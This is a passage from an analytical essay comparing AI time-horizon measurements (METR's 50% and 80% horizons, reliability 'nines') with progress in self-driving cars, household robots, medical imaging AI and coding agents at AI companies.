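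Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of this range in 2023, so the trend since then probably exaggerates progress. But the best horizon had already reached about an hour by early 2025, and its growth from one hour to 27 in about 21 months still means a doubling roughly every four months. Some of that growth may reflect METR's switch to new tasks.

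### From half the time to nearly always

A taxi that completed half its journeys would be useless, so a 50% horizon says little about whether anyone can leave a system alone. With a constant chance of failure per minute, the horizon at a success rate *p* is

horizon at *p* = 50% horizon × ln(1/*p*) ÷ ln 2.

At 99% success, the horizon is about 69 times shorter than at 50%, so it falls from 27 hours to about 23 minutes. By this calculation, the best public models of November 2026 could do a task that takes a skilled person 23 minutes, failing once in a hundred attempts.

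Even that is probably too optimistic, given METR's measurements at 80% success. tdo (2025) relays the figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, The Decoder reports those for Opus 4.5 in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and METR (2026) reports those for Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failures came at a constant rate | 80% horizon from METR's data |
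|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | About 1 h 10 min |

The measured 80% horizons are roughly two to three and a half times shorter than a constant failure rate would imply, which the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed as a simple starting assumption. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that an agent is probably more likely to fail early in a task than late. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

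METR's own model has the same property. It gives the chance of success at a task of length *t* as

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, the two measured horizons imply a β of about 0.6. Extending that curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while the constant rate gives about ten minutes.

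Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR showed how much a few failures on easy tasks can change the estimates by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

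The shallow curve also means that each added nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in the odds of failure, takes more doublings of the horizon. Under METR's model, if β is 0.6, one doubling cuts the odds of failing a given task by only about a third. A tenfold cut then takes 5.6 doublings instead of 3.3, or about 20 months at the latest rate. AI would still gain nines on software tasks more than three times as fast as Tesla does on driving, by METR's figure, but its lead would be smaller than it looks from the doubling times.

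This calculation assumes that reliability improves at the same pace as the 50% horizon. METR reports that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar and expects the same at higher success rates, but they can diverge over a few months. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was hardly any longer. Opus 4.6 came six months after GPT-5 and had an 80% horizon nearly three times as long, though METR had also corrected its method in the meantime.

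An agent's failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the model always fails, but an employer who can identify them in advance can avoid giving them to the model, much as Waymo keeps its cars off roads they can't handle. The model could then be far more reliable on the remaining tasks than its overall average, even without improving.

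### Tasks that a computer can check

The fastest gains have come in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train a model on such problems by letting it make many attempts and reinforcing the ones that pass. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

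METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The newest designs were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it, but METR hasn't yet measured a trend for such work.

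Neither task is physical or dangerous, so both interpretations of the driving delay are incomplete. Driving also lacks a quick automatic check, which fits Narayanan's explanation that AI does best where the rules are fixed and the answers are easy to check. If that explanation is right, progress should be slow in some office work as well as in driving.

### Chores without danger

Household robots are a good test of whether progress on physical tasks is slow even when safety isn't at stake, because many of their mistakes, such as a badly folded shirt, are harmless. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which software controls a simulated robot through 50 household chores, the winning entry earned 26% of the available points, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

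No one can get hurt in a simulation, and a team can run as many practice attempts as its computers allow, so high stakes and slow field trials can't explain the low score. The remaining explanation is that seeing, handling objects and carrying out a long sequence of movements are difficult. This favours the view that the delay in driving reflects something about physical work. But the result is a year old, and a single score doesn't show how fast robots are improving.

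There is less evidence about the pace. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots, which can fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, had roughly halved their failure rate on some of the hardest tasks by learning from their own attempts and from human corrections. That is a gain of about a third of a nine. It is one improvement on a few tasks, measured by the company itself, so it can't establish an annual rate.

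Computer use is an intermediate case, because an agent that looks at the screen and moves the pointer has to see and act, but nothing physical is at stake. In 2025 METR found horizons for this work 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. In one benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks featured in more than 75% of the failures that its designers examined, even when the agent's plan was sound. But the horizon was doubling about as fast as in the other digital tasks and was only about two years behind. So weak perception and aim can shorten a system's horizon without slowing its growth. If household robots followed the same pattern, they would start late and then catch up quickly, but nobody has measured them well enough to tell whether they would.

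### Scans without a steering wheel

Reading medical scans is digital work, but a missed tumour can kill. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists still read most scans. Ford made its promise and Musk predicted a coast-to-coast drive in the same year, but roads, weather and in-car computers can't explain why Hinton's forecast failed.

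But AI became useful in radiology without replacing radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's goal of showing that screening with AI was no worse. It also required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

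Because a human read every scan, the trial shows that AI can safely reduce a radiologist's work, but not that it can do the job alone. In driving terms, the software was closer to Level 2 than to Level 4. The trial is evidence against the idea that serious consequences alone keep AI out of a field, but it gives little evidence about how long full independence would take.

In April 2018, before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In its trial, it detected about 87% of the patients who needed a referral, which is less than one nine (90%). A car that missed one pedestrian in eight would be unacceptable, but diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly and patients with a negative result return for another test, so there is often another chance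 to detect a missed case. The number of nines a task requires seems to depend less on how bad an error could be than on how much time there is to catch it. Driving allows hardly any time, which favours the view that it is unusual.

### Agents at work on real software

Commercial software is the most direct test of the general lesson. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents performed inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model for users).

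A success rate of 46% at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about that length or a little less. METR's best figure is 27 hours, about ten times as long. This gap is only a rough measure of how much easier test problems are than real work, because METR and OpenAI may have tested different models. But if AI improved as fast at real work as on the tests, its performance on real work would lag by only a year.

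The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal results from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from internal results at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. These ratios imply that agents could handle real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

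Naam considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If nobody could have completed 15% of them, perhaps because the instructions left out something essential, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the 94% horizon is about a tenth of the 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

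His finding about growth matters more for the comparison with driving. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than in extrapolations from benchmarks. This is some of the best evidence for the general lesson, since it suggests that driving may look slow partly because METR measured it on real roads. But four months at one company is a short record. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, just as Tesla owners may try harder roads.

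Another year of data should show which pace is right. If the horizon at OpenAI doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 12 minutes to about two hours by late 2027. It will reach only about 18 minutes by then at the pace METR measured for Tesla.
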